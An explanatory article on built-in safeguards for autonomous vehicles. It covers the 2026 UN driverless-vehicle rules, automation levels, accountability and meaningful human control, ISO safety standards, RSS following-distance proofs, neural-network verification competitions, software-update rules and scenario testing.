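# Built-in safeguards for autonomous systems: verification, malfunction reporting and data recording as means of oversight

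## What built-in safeguards are and what oversight needs from them

Built-in safeguards for autonomous systems are features that engineers design into a machine, and duties that regulators place on its maker, so that people can find out what the machine is doing, correct it, and answer for it afterwards. They include verified software, tests before release, fault warnings, location signals and crash recorders. Cars, drones, ships and weapons all have some of these safeguards, and road vehicles have the most developed set.

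On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which works under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted international rules for driverless road vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rulemaking, lists two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and at least two rounds of planned amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated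 30 July, the UN Regulation applies only to treaty parties that have neither objected nor opted out.

### Automated driving, its limits and its fallback

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task continuously while engaged. Draft UN guidance on GlobalAutoRegs defines that task as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". It includes steering, braking and changing lanes, but not choosing the destination.

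Engineers and lawmakers usually describe driving automation by the six levels, 0 to 5, of the J3016 standard. Its publisher, SAE International (2021), describes its use as "entirely voluntary". At Level 1, the vehicle helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, driver assistance, it controls both, but a human must supervise constantly. Level 3 is the lowest level at which a vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS). The system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person, called the fallback user, must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no fallback user within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive.

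ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines the level of automation by the feature engaged at the time and the roles expected of the user, the system and the rest of the vehicle. The common phrase "a Level 3 car" is therefore misleading, because the same car can run at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 on the motorway. A car running at Level 2 also stays at Level 2 if the driver falls asleep, because the level depends on what the driver is expected to do. After a crash, the make and model are therefore little help in determining who should have been driving.

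A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The boundaries of an ODD are often unclear. A report from the US Department of Transportation gives rain as an example. Rain varies from light to heavy, and developers have trouble saying where one category ends. If the maker has defined the ODD vaguely, an investigator may be unable to establish whether a car was inside its ODD when it crashed.

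When an ADS cannot continue driving, it brings the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, a stable, stopped state that older texts call a "minimal risk condition". *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives typical reasons: mechanical breakdown, failure of the ADS, departure from the ODD, or a driver who does not respond to a request to take over. Under the draft UN guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. The guidance does not specify where the vehicle should stop, which might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

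Some of those places are much more dangerous than others, but the older term did not distinguish between them. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting it in two. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limits of everything involved, including the ADS. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of any weakness in the ADS. If the shoulder is clear and the steering works, but the maker built the ADS only to brake in its lane, a stop in live traffic meets the attainable condition but not the expected one. The same gap appeared in the drafting of the UN rules. In an April 2026 comment, logged under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that a maker would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe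 spot.

### The safeguards and the people who use them

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that a system that meets those requirements is safe and fit for its real use. A car can pass verification and still be unsafe if its specification leaves out cyclists. The maker does both kinds of checking first, and regulators and courts tend to see the documentation later.

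Test and evaluation means running the system in simulation, on tracks and in the field, and judging the results. The maker's engineers use the results to find faults, and regulators use them to decide whether to allow the vehicle on public roads.

A safety case is a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It goes with a safety management system, the audited processes the maker uses to find and control risk over the system's life. Regulators are the main readers of safety cases, and the UN rules rely heavily on both. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these documents and on later monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A regulator that relies on a safety case is judging an argument the maker wrote, so oversight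 depends a good deal on whether the regulator has the staff to examine that argument critically.

Fault detection and warnings serve the people who can still respond: the occupant, the fallback user, and remote staff monitoring a fleet. Sometimes none of them can, and the vehicle has to handle the failure without human help. Draft UN text posted on GlobalAutoRegs therefore has the manufacturer describe how the system handles failure, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of automated functions.

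In-service monitoring and reporting is the maker's duty to monitor deployed systems and tell the authority about certain events. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as a "regulatory feedback loop", fed by reports of critical and significant occurrences. It gives the regulator a view across the whole fleet, which no single occupant has.

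Location and identity signals link a moving machine to someone responsible for it. Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, is the clearest example. A police officer can use it while the drone is in the air, and an investigator can use it afterwards.

Recorders mainly serve investigators and courts, but also the manufacturer's engineers. An event data recorder (EDR) stores vehicle data from the seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when automation was on, what it prompted people to do, and how it behaved around specified events.

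### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is people's ability to know what a system is doing and to correct or stop it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. A remote operator who stops a car before it reaches a flooded underpass exercises effective oversight without anyone having to account for what happened. A court that fines a manufacturer three years after a fatal crash holds the manufacturer accountable, but had no way to stop the car on the day of the crash.

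The narrow sense of accountability used here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions and wanted a test strict enough to show whether an official was accountable at all. He requires an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed the last element, but Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The forum need not impose consequences itself. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure, and crash investigators who can only recommend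 changes are in much the same position.

By this standard, a maker that posts crash statistics on its website is usefully transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone, because no particular body can question it. Bovens treats control as broader than accountability. Control includes orders, incentives and regulations that steer conduct in advance. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect to be questioned later tend to behave differently now. A log of a car's braking is evidence, and it becomes part of an account only when a person or company has to explain to a forum why the car brakes as it does.

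Finding the right person to hold accountable is hard when so many officials handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A driverless taxi involves at least as many people, from the sensor supplier to the remote staff. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account. It can call the person at the top and leave that person to deal with subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which he thinks is seldom fair. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which he considers morally far more adequate. Unlike holding the organisation to account, judging individuals requires the forum to work out who did what, and good records of design decisions and warnings would make that feasible.

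### Meaningful human control

Bovens starts from conduct that somebody has to explain. Autonomous machines raise an earlier worry, that no human controlled the outcome in a way that would make blame fair. Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons responded with the slogan "meaningful human control", which won wide agreement partly because nobody had said what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it. They drew on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control of machines.

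They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the facts that those reasons concern. The test is counterfactual, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, so the system must also respond correctly in situations that did not arise. For example, a weapon's sensors would have to register children at the target if children were there, and only then. Their example of failure is a classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake by checking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car would fail in the same way if it braked for pedestrians because it detected the stripes on a crossing, since it would not brake for someone who walked out between junctions.

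Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons count, beyond insisting that the reasons be human. For cars, they suggest the traffic rules set by public authorities and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not a particular driver's own interpretation of them. They also accept the awkward result that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants. Control in their sense therefore does not guarantee decent behaviour.

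Tracing, the other condition, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody meets the condition because no one person combines an understanding of the weapon with an awareness of their own responsibility. The same split could arise between a carmaker's perception team and the driver who bought the car.

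The robotics ethicist Peter Asaro, among others, holds the stricter view that control is meaningful only if a human operator makes a decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a person can exercise control through devices and at a distance, as long as the system's behaviour still meets the tracking and tracing conditions. Nearness guarantees little, since an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls almost nothing. They also do not think that existing military procedure is enough. A commander would have an official duty to judge the weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and the chances of switching it off in time, among other things, but might not be able to.

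The reply seems right for cars, since no one could approve each use of the brakes. It will not satisfy people who think that a human owes it to the target of lethal force to make the decision at the time, but their objection is about more than control. If control can be exercised months earlier, in a design office, a witness at the roadside cannot see it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and the evidence for this has to come from tests, documents and records.

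### The moral crumple zone

When such evidence is missing or late, people still look for someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility tends to fall on a human who had limited control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation.

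Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard, is her most detailed aviation case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work, so control passed to the crew. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The wings then met the air so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. They mentioned only further down that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not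 yet on this aircraft.

Elish connects this with how regulators certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover itself fails, the certification does not cover the failure, which can then only be classified as pilot error.

Elish finds a similar pattern on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had misrecognised the pedestrian and that automatic braking, which might have stopped the car, was off. The safety driver had been looking down, and there was concern that she was watching a video. Elish objects that accounts of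 these cases focus only on what the operators did, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the software and its manufacturer were blamed instead of the technicians. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already been running for months, and that the technicians had no sign of trouble except patients' reports of pain. Perhaps the technicians escaped blame because investigators had time to gather evidence before the press reported the accidents. One counterexample is weak support for that explanation, and Elish writes about American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Still, her cases give a fair idea of what an investigator needs to establish early.

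### Five questions for any safeguard

Who or what was in control depends on which feature was engaged and what the human was supposed to be doing, and this can change in the last seconds before a crash.

Oversight requires knowing what the system detected and decided. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a car responds to pedestrians or to painted stripes.

Oversight needs to establish whether a person was warned in time to act. The warning must be intelligible and leave enough time for a tired or distracted person to respond. Flight 447 shows why counting alarms is not enough, since its crew had many warnings.

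**Who knew of the fault beforehand?** To answer this, investigators look beyond the vehicle to suppliers, managers and sometimes the regulator. In another of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged the morning it happened, but chose to keep the reactor running.

Overseers need to know who could change or stop the system. A passenger in a self-driving car may have a stop button, while the maker may be able to alter the software in every car it has sold. The maker's power is much larger and carries a larger duty to explain how it was used.

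| Question | Safeguards meant to answer it | Who mainly needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was in control? | DSSAD record of when automation was on; Remote ID and other identity signals | Investigator, court |
| What did the system detect and decide? | Verification, test and evaluation before release; EDR and DSSAD data afterwards | Maker, regulator, investigator |
| Was a person told in time to act? | Fault detection, warnings and takeover requests; DSSAD record of those requests | Occupant, fallback user, remote staff, investigator |
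| Who knew of the fault beforehand? | Verification and test results; safety case; safety management system; in-service monitoring and reporting | Regulator, court |
| Who could change or stop the system? | Takeover controls and remote links; fallback to a mitigated risk condition; safety management system; in-service reports that prompt a fix or a recall | Occupant, remote staff, maker, regulator |

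## Verifying the software against its requirements

Verification can only be as good as the written requirements behind it. Carmakers have an established process for turning hazards into requirements and requirements into tests, and most of it also applies to automated driving systems. The process is harder to apply to learned software, because engineers did not write its rules.

### From a hazard to a test

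Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously. Under ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's main standard for hardware and software faults in vehicles, they rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle meets the situation, and how well the driver or others could still avoid harm. The ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in town would be rated D because the injuries could be fatal, cars drive in town every day, and nobody on board can step in. In ordinary cars, the third rating lowers many hazards by a level or two because an alert driver can often prevent harm, but most of that reduction no longer applies without a driver.

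Engineers derive a safety goal from each hazard, and requirements from each goal. "The car must brake for pedestrians" is too general a goal to test. One requirement derived from it might be that the system must detect a failed front camera within 100 milliseconds and start bringing the car to a mitigated risk condition. Engineers number each requirement and link it to the code that implements it and the test that exercises it. They can follow the links in both directions to find requirements without tests and code that no requirement calls for. After a crash, an investigator can use the same links to find out whether anyone had considered the failure and who approved the test.

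Reviewers then read the requirements, the design and the code. They can catch a missing requirement, which tests seldom reveal because engineers derive the tests from the same requirements. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as by cutting power to the camera, corrupting a value in memory or holding back a message, and time the system's response. This method works well for failures that someone has anticipated.

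The final check is made by people who did not do the work. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 calls for checkers from outside the responsible department, with separate management, resources and release authority. They can still work for the same company, so when a maker describes its software as independently assessed, it is worth asking who employs the checkers.

### What the standards leave out

ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions by setting failure-rate targets for hardware and a disciplined process for software. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the driving-technology supplier Mobileye, think the standard handles malfunctions well. But they argue that a car with no faults "can still crash into everyone and everything" if its driving logic is bad.

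ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers part of that gap. It addresses harm that occurs without any fault, such as when the camera works and the code runs as written but low sun hides a pedestrian. The software that misrecognised the woman in Tempe is another example. Under the standard, the maker classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. It redesigns the system or narrows its ODD until the known unsafe scenarios pose an acceptable risk, and it searches for unknown unsafe ones, mostly through simulation and road tests. Nobody can count the unsafe scenarios that remain undiscovered. The maker also chooses and defends its own threshold for acceptable risk, so two makers can follow the standard and accept different levels of risk.

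ISO has a separate document for machine learning, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It adds a category for learned software, the "output insufficiency", where a model gives a poor answer although nothing has broken. Makers have to derive safety requirements for the model, choose an architecture that limits the damage from bad outputs, and manage the training data as part of the safety work. According to ISO, the document covers machine learning in general and does not go into specific methods such as deep neural networks. Most perception systems use deep neural networks, so makers have to work out the hardest part themselves.

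ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers Level 3 and Level 4 features from design through verification and validation to operation after release. The scope statement on BSI's website exempts any system already in operation or under development when the document was published in April 2025, so the document does not apply to robotaxi services running at that time. ISO had marked it for revision by December 2025 and did the same with ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so neither text is settled.

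These standards all assume that engineers can list what might go wrong, which is hardest to do for the driving networks that perform best. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) describes this difficulty well.

### A following distance that can be proved

Formal verification replaces chosen test cases with a mathematical argument that covers every case in a defined set. It needs a rule precise enough to reason about. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues supplied one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The simplest formula gives the distance a car must keep from the car ahead:

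d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the minimum safe gap between the two bumpers (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
- v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the lead car.
- ρ is the following car's response time.
- a is the hardest the following car might accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking the following car will apply after that.
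- B is the hardest braking expected of the lead car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². During the response time the follower covers 10 m at its original speed and another 0.25 m by accelerating, which brings it to 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 441/8, or about 55.1 m, so it travels 65.4 m in all. The lead car stops in 400/16, or 25 m. The difference, about 40.4 m, is the safe gap.

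The proof works by induction over time. Cars that start at a safe distance cannot collide without first passing through a moment when the gap becomes unsafe. From that moment, the follower may accelerate by at most a during the response time, then must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is too short. The formula gives the distance from which this response avoids a collision even if the lead car brakes at B. The episode therefore ends with the follower at a safe distance or stopped, and the same argument applies to the next episode.

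The result depends on its assumptions. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the follower needs 45.4 m, and a car keeping 40.4 m may hit it. An engineer could assume the worst and set B to infinity, but the follower would then keep 65.4 m, as if every car ahead could stop instantly, and normal traffic would be impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because they determine what a careful driver may expect of others. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that such models need, but does not set the values.

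Other RSS rules deal with cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and evasive action. Together, the rules are meant to guarantee that the car never causes a crash, though it can still be in one, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it. The car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one. This keeps the computation small and the proof manageable, but it requires rules that don't conflict with each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the one requiring it to brake for the car ahead.

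*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) implemented the following-distance rule in software. Its proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine digital decisions with physical motion, and its method for translating the model into Python code keeps the proof valid for the code. A regulator can rely on a result like this more than on any number of test drives, as long as the car meets the proof's assumptions.

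One assumption is that the car measures the gap and the lead car's speed correctly. If the sensors report a gap of 41 m when it is really 36 m, the planner classifies the gap as safe and carries on. If the lead car then brakes as hard as it can, the follower has 36 + 25 = 61 m in which to stop and needs 65.4 m. An error in speed can do more harm. If the gap is 41 m but the lead car is travelling at 15 m/s when the sensors report 20 m/s, the true safe gap is 51.3 m. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can, the follower has about 55 m in which to stop and hits it, although the planner has followed the rule exactly.

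Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors with a separate, statistical argument. They estimate that with at least two independent subsystems detecting each object, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing, whereas a purely statistical case for the whole car would take a billion hours. The estimate depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. Cameras and laser scanners often fail for different reasons, but thick fog degrades both.

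Researchers have also tried to include perception in safety proofs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes how Hsieh and colleagues replaced the vision system with a simpler approximation so that they could verify the rest. But according to the paper, they checked the approximation's precision only by experiment, so no formal guarantee connected the real system's errors to safety.

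### Why a perception network has no complete specification

A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 60 metres" refers to people and distances, but the network receives only pixel values. To verify the network in full, an engineer would need a formula that determines, for every possible image, whether it shows a pedestrian within 60 metres, and that formula could replace the network in the car.

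Makers work from labelled images instead. Each image gives the right answer for one case, and even a million of them don't specify what the network should do with the images in between. Engineers can precisely define a narrower property called local robustness, which requires that the network's answer for a given image stay the same when no pixel changes by more than some small amount. This property does not test whether the original answer was right. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them might pass such a check on every photograph in its collection.

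Small pixel changes also correspond to little of what happens on a road. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set of images wide enough to include the same street at night also includes images that no camera could produce. A failure in that set may be irrelevant to driving, while a proof over a much narrower set does not cover the street at night.

Requirements are easier to write for networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and engineers have written ten safety properties in terms of these inputs.

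### What the tools can prove today

Most leading tools use bound propagation. They read the network's trained weights and push a range of inputs through the layers to compute a range that contains every possible output for those inputs. If that output range is safe, every input in the set is safe. If it is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation. The number of pieces can grow very fast. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers accept looser bounds so that they can verify larger networks.

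An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The leading tools in both years used bound propagation on graphics processors. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 1,182.

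| Networks in the 2026 competition | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: about 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Turn advice obeys ten safety properties | 139 proved and 47 broken, of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier: 138 million parameters | Label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector: images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 proved, of 72 |
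| Vision transformers: 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers: 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Label survives pixel changes of five sizes | None proved and 36 broken, of 45 |
| Networks that generate a road image and estimate the distance to a vehicle in it: 0.5 to 68 million parameters | Estimate stays close to the distance requested | 8 proved and 12 broken, of 21 |

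The difficulty of verification depends on the property and the type of network as well as on size, so the large network in the table is less impressive than it looks. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which are roughly a hundredth the size of VGG-16. The distance networks matter more for RSS because its formula uses the gap to the vehicle ahead. In over half of those problems, the estimated distance could leave its permitted range, although the images came from a generator rather than a road. The YOLO images are much smaller than those from a production car, which may have several cameras of a million pixels or more.

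Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, was right on 57% of its test images. α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable under pixel changes of 8/255 for only 35%.

The verification tools make mistakes too. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, took no penalties in the main track. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. ACT may have used a better method, but it also drew ten penalties elsewhere, and the people who set those 200 problems had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so a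 false proof there would probably go unnoticed. Even sound tools can give conflicting results in borderline cases. On a set of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, the totals imply that α,β-CROWN proved at least one property for which two rivals reported a counterexample, yet no tool was penalised. The scoring rules allow this when a counterexample misses by no more than 0.0001, which rounding could explain. A court that receives a "mathematically proved" certificate should therefore ask which tool produced it and whether a second one agreed.

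Ghalan and colleagues tested a property closer to real driving. In a simulator, they trained four small networks to steer a car from camera images at a constant 20 mph. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, simple switching elements common in modern networks. For each position on the route, they rendered the view in clear conditions and again in fog, at night or with the sun low, then blended the two images using a parameter that ran from 0 (clear) to 1 (full disturbance). The tool had to bound the steering for all values of this parameter at once. They set the tolerable steering error at about 0.8 degrees, based on the 0.67 m left on either side of a 2.16 m car in a 3.5 m lane.

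The calculation identified conditions in which a network trained only on clear views failed, without anyone driving the car again. It also gave what Ghalan and colleagues call preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths, which tests at only the two extremes would miss. This is an improvement over pixel changes, but a limited one. An equal blend of a day image and a night image may not match what a camera records at dusk. The team had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it at random. They had also tried a formula for fog that looked convincing, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, which shows how easily a proof can cover the wrong conditions.

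### When an update reopens the question

All this evidence applies to only one version of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a maker bases its safety claim on miles driven, changing even one line of the planning code means driving all the miles again, which they put at 30 billion. In practice makers analyse the impact of each change. They trace the altered code to its requirements and tests, rerun those tests, and add a regression suite, a fixed collection of old tests meant to show that nothing else has got worse. Tracing is less useful for a learned network because retraining can shift weights throughout it. Any bounds computed from the old weights then no longer apply, and engineers cannot identify a part that stayed the same.

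UN Regulation No. 156 governs how vehicle makers manage software updates. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). Countries that apply it approve a vehicle type only if the maker has an audited software update management system. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the maker needs records that show, whenever the authority asks, what software each vehicle type is running. Macnica, an electronics distributor, lists the steps for each update: identifying the software, deciding whether the change matters for approval, checking what depends on it, judging its effect on safe driving, and documenting all of this. Software tied to a particular regulation can carry an identifier called an RXSWIN. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering software, whose identifier begins with RX79 because UN Regulation No.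 79 covers steering. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state.

These rules let an investigator reliably establish which software was running, but they do much less to show that the software was safe. The authority audits the process, while the maker makes the first judgement on whether an update affects the approval. If the maker decides that it does not, the update can reach the fleet without the authority examining it.

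A regression can get through this process even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose a maker installs a more accurate perception network that takes longer to run, raising the car's response time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. The new network scores better on every recorded scene. The planner is unchanged, so its proof and tests still pass, and it still keeps a distance of 40.4 m at 20 m/s. With the slower response, the formula requires 46.7 m. The maker has correctly identified, documented and installed the update, but every car in the fleet now follows more than 6 m too closely at that speed. The impact analysis would have caught the problem only if someone had recorded the 0.5-second response time as a requirement on the perception software.

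## Testing and evaluating behaviour before release

A simple test could have caught the car that follows 6 m too closely. Engineers could drive it behind another car at 20 m/s, have the lead car brake hard, and time the response. They would notice that the new version starts braking 0.2 seconds later than the old one, even without a written requirement for response time. Testing can therefore reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify. But each test covers one situation, and far more situations arise on the road than anyone can stage. Test engineers have to decide which situations to try, where to try them and how much to infer from the results.

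### From operating conditions to a list of tests

Engineers start from the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. For a driverless taxi that works on city streets at up to 50 km/h, they list what it will meet, such as junctions, parked vans, cyclists and cars cutting in. They first describe each entry in a sentence, such as "a car cuts in from the left". They then add ranges, such as 20 to 50 km/h for the other car's speed, and finally pick exact values for each run. They call these stages functional, logical and concrete scenarios. They also take scenarios from crash databases, recorded drives and the hazard analysis.

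If a cut-in has eight variables and engineers try ten values of each, they have 100 million concrete scenarios, which would take 63 years to drive at 20 seconds each. A computer cluster can simulate that much driving for one kind of event, but a test track cannot accommodate it, so engineers test a sample. One common method, pairwise testing, includes every pair of values at least once, which here takes fewer than 200 runs. It finds faults that need two conditions to appear but can miss those that need three. In Tempe, Uber's test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, in the dark and away from any crosswalk. A pairwise test set could include every two of those conditions together without ever combining all three.

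A claim of "95% scenario coverage" means little unless the maker says what the 95% is a share of. It could be a share of the maker's own list of scenarios, which leaves out any that nobody thought of. It could also be a share of the fleet's expected mileage, in which case the uncovered 5% might include most of the fatal situations.

Statisticians can use the Good–Turing method to estimate roughly how often a system will meet kinds of encounter that are missing from its records. Suppose engineers sort 100,000 recorded encounters into kinds and find 50 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is then about 50 in 100,000. A fleet with a million encounters a day would at first meet about 500 a day of kinds not in the records. Most would be harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters.

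### Simulation, then track, then road

Most test runs take place in simulation because it costs little and nobody gets hurt. The simplest kind of simulator gives the planning software the exact position of every object, so the run tests decisions but not perception. A fuller simulator generates camera and laser data and tests the whole system, including perception. Engineers also replay recorded drives with new software, but the recorded road users cannot react to it. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers that react solve this problem, as long as they react as people would.

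Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with its own system in the drivers' places. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the system avoids human mistakes. The results are much weaker evidence about the system's own mistakes, because human crashes don't include the situations that people handle without trouble but a machine might not.

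Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors. Engineers can repeat a dangerous manoeuvre with a soft dummy and measure the result to the centimetre. However, they can do only perhaps hundreds of such runs, and a dummy on a motorised platform doesn't reproduce pedestrian behaviour such as hesitating at the kerb or waving the car through.

Testing on public roads exposes autonomous vehicles to situations their makers did not anticipate. Makers usually begin road testing with a safety driver who can take over, and they turn whatever goes wrong into new simulated scenarios. They cannot produce a rare event on demand on a real street or repeat one exactly, so a month of road testing without problems may only mean that nothing difficult happened.

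### Checking a simulator against the real car

Because most of the testing is done in simulation, an overseer needs some reason to trust the results. UN News reports that the UN rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving, the draft applies the same idea to track and road tests. Earlier UN guidelines on testing methods listed five things to assess about a simulation: what it can do, how closely it matches real data, how sound its code is, whether its users are trained and whether it suits the claim at issue.

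The test team checks the simulator mainly by comparing it with physical tests. The team runs a scenario on the track and records the speeds, positions and road grip. It then runs the same scenario in the simulator with those values and compares the two results. The team should set the acceptable difference beforehand and reserve some track runs for the comparison rather than using them to tune the simulator.

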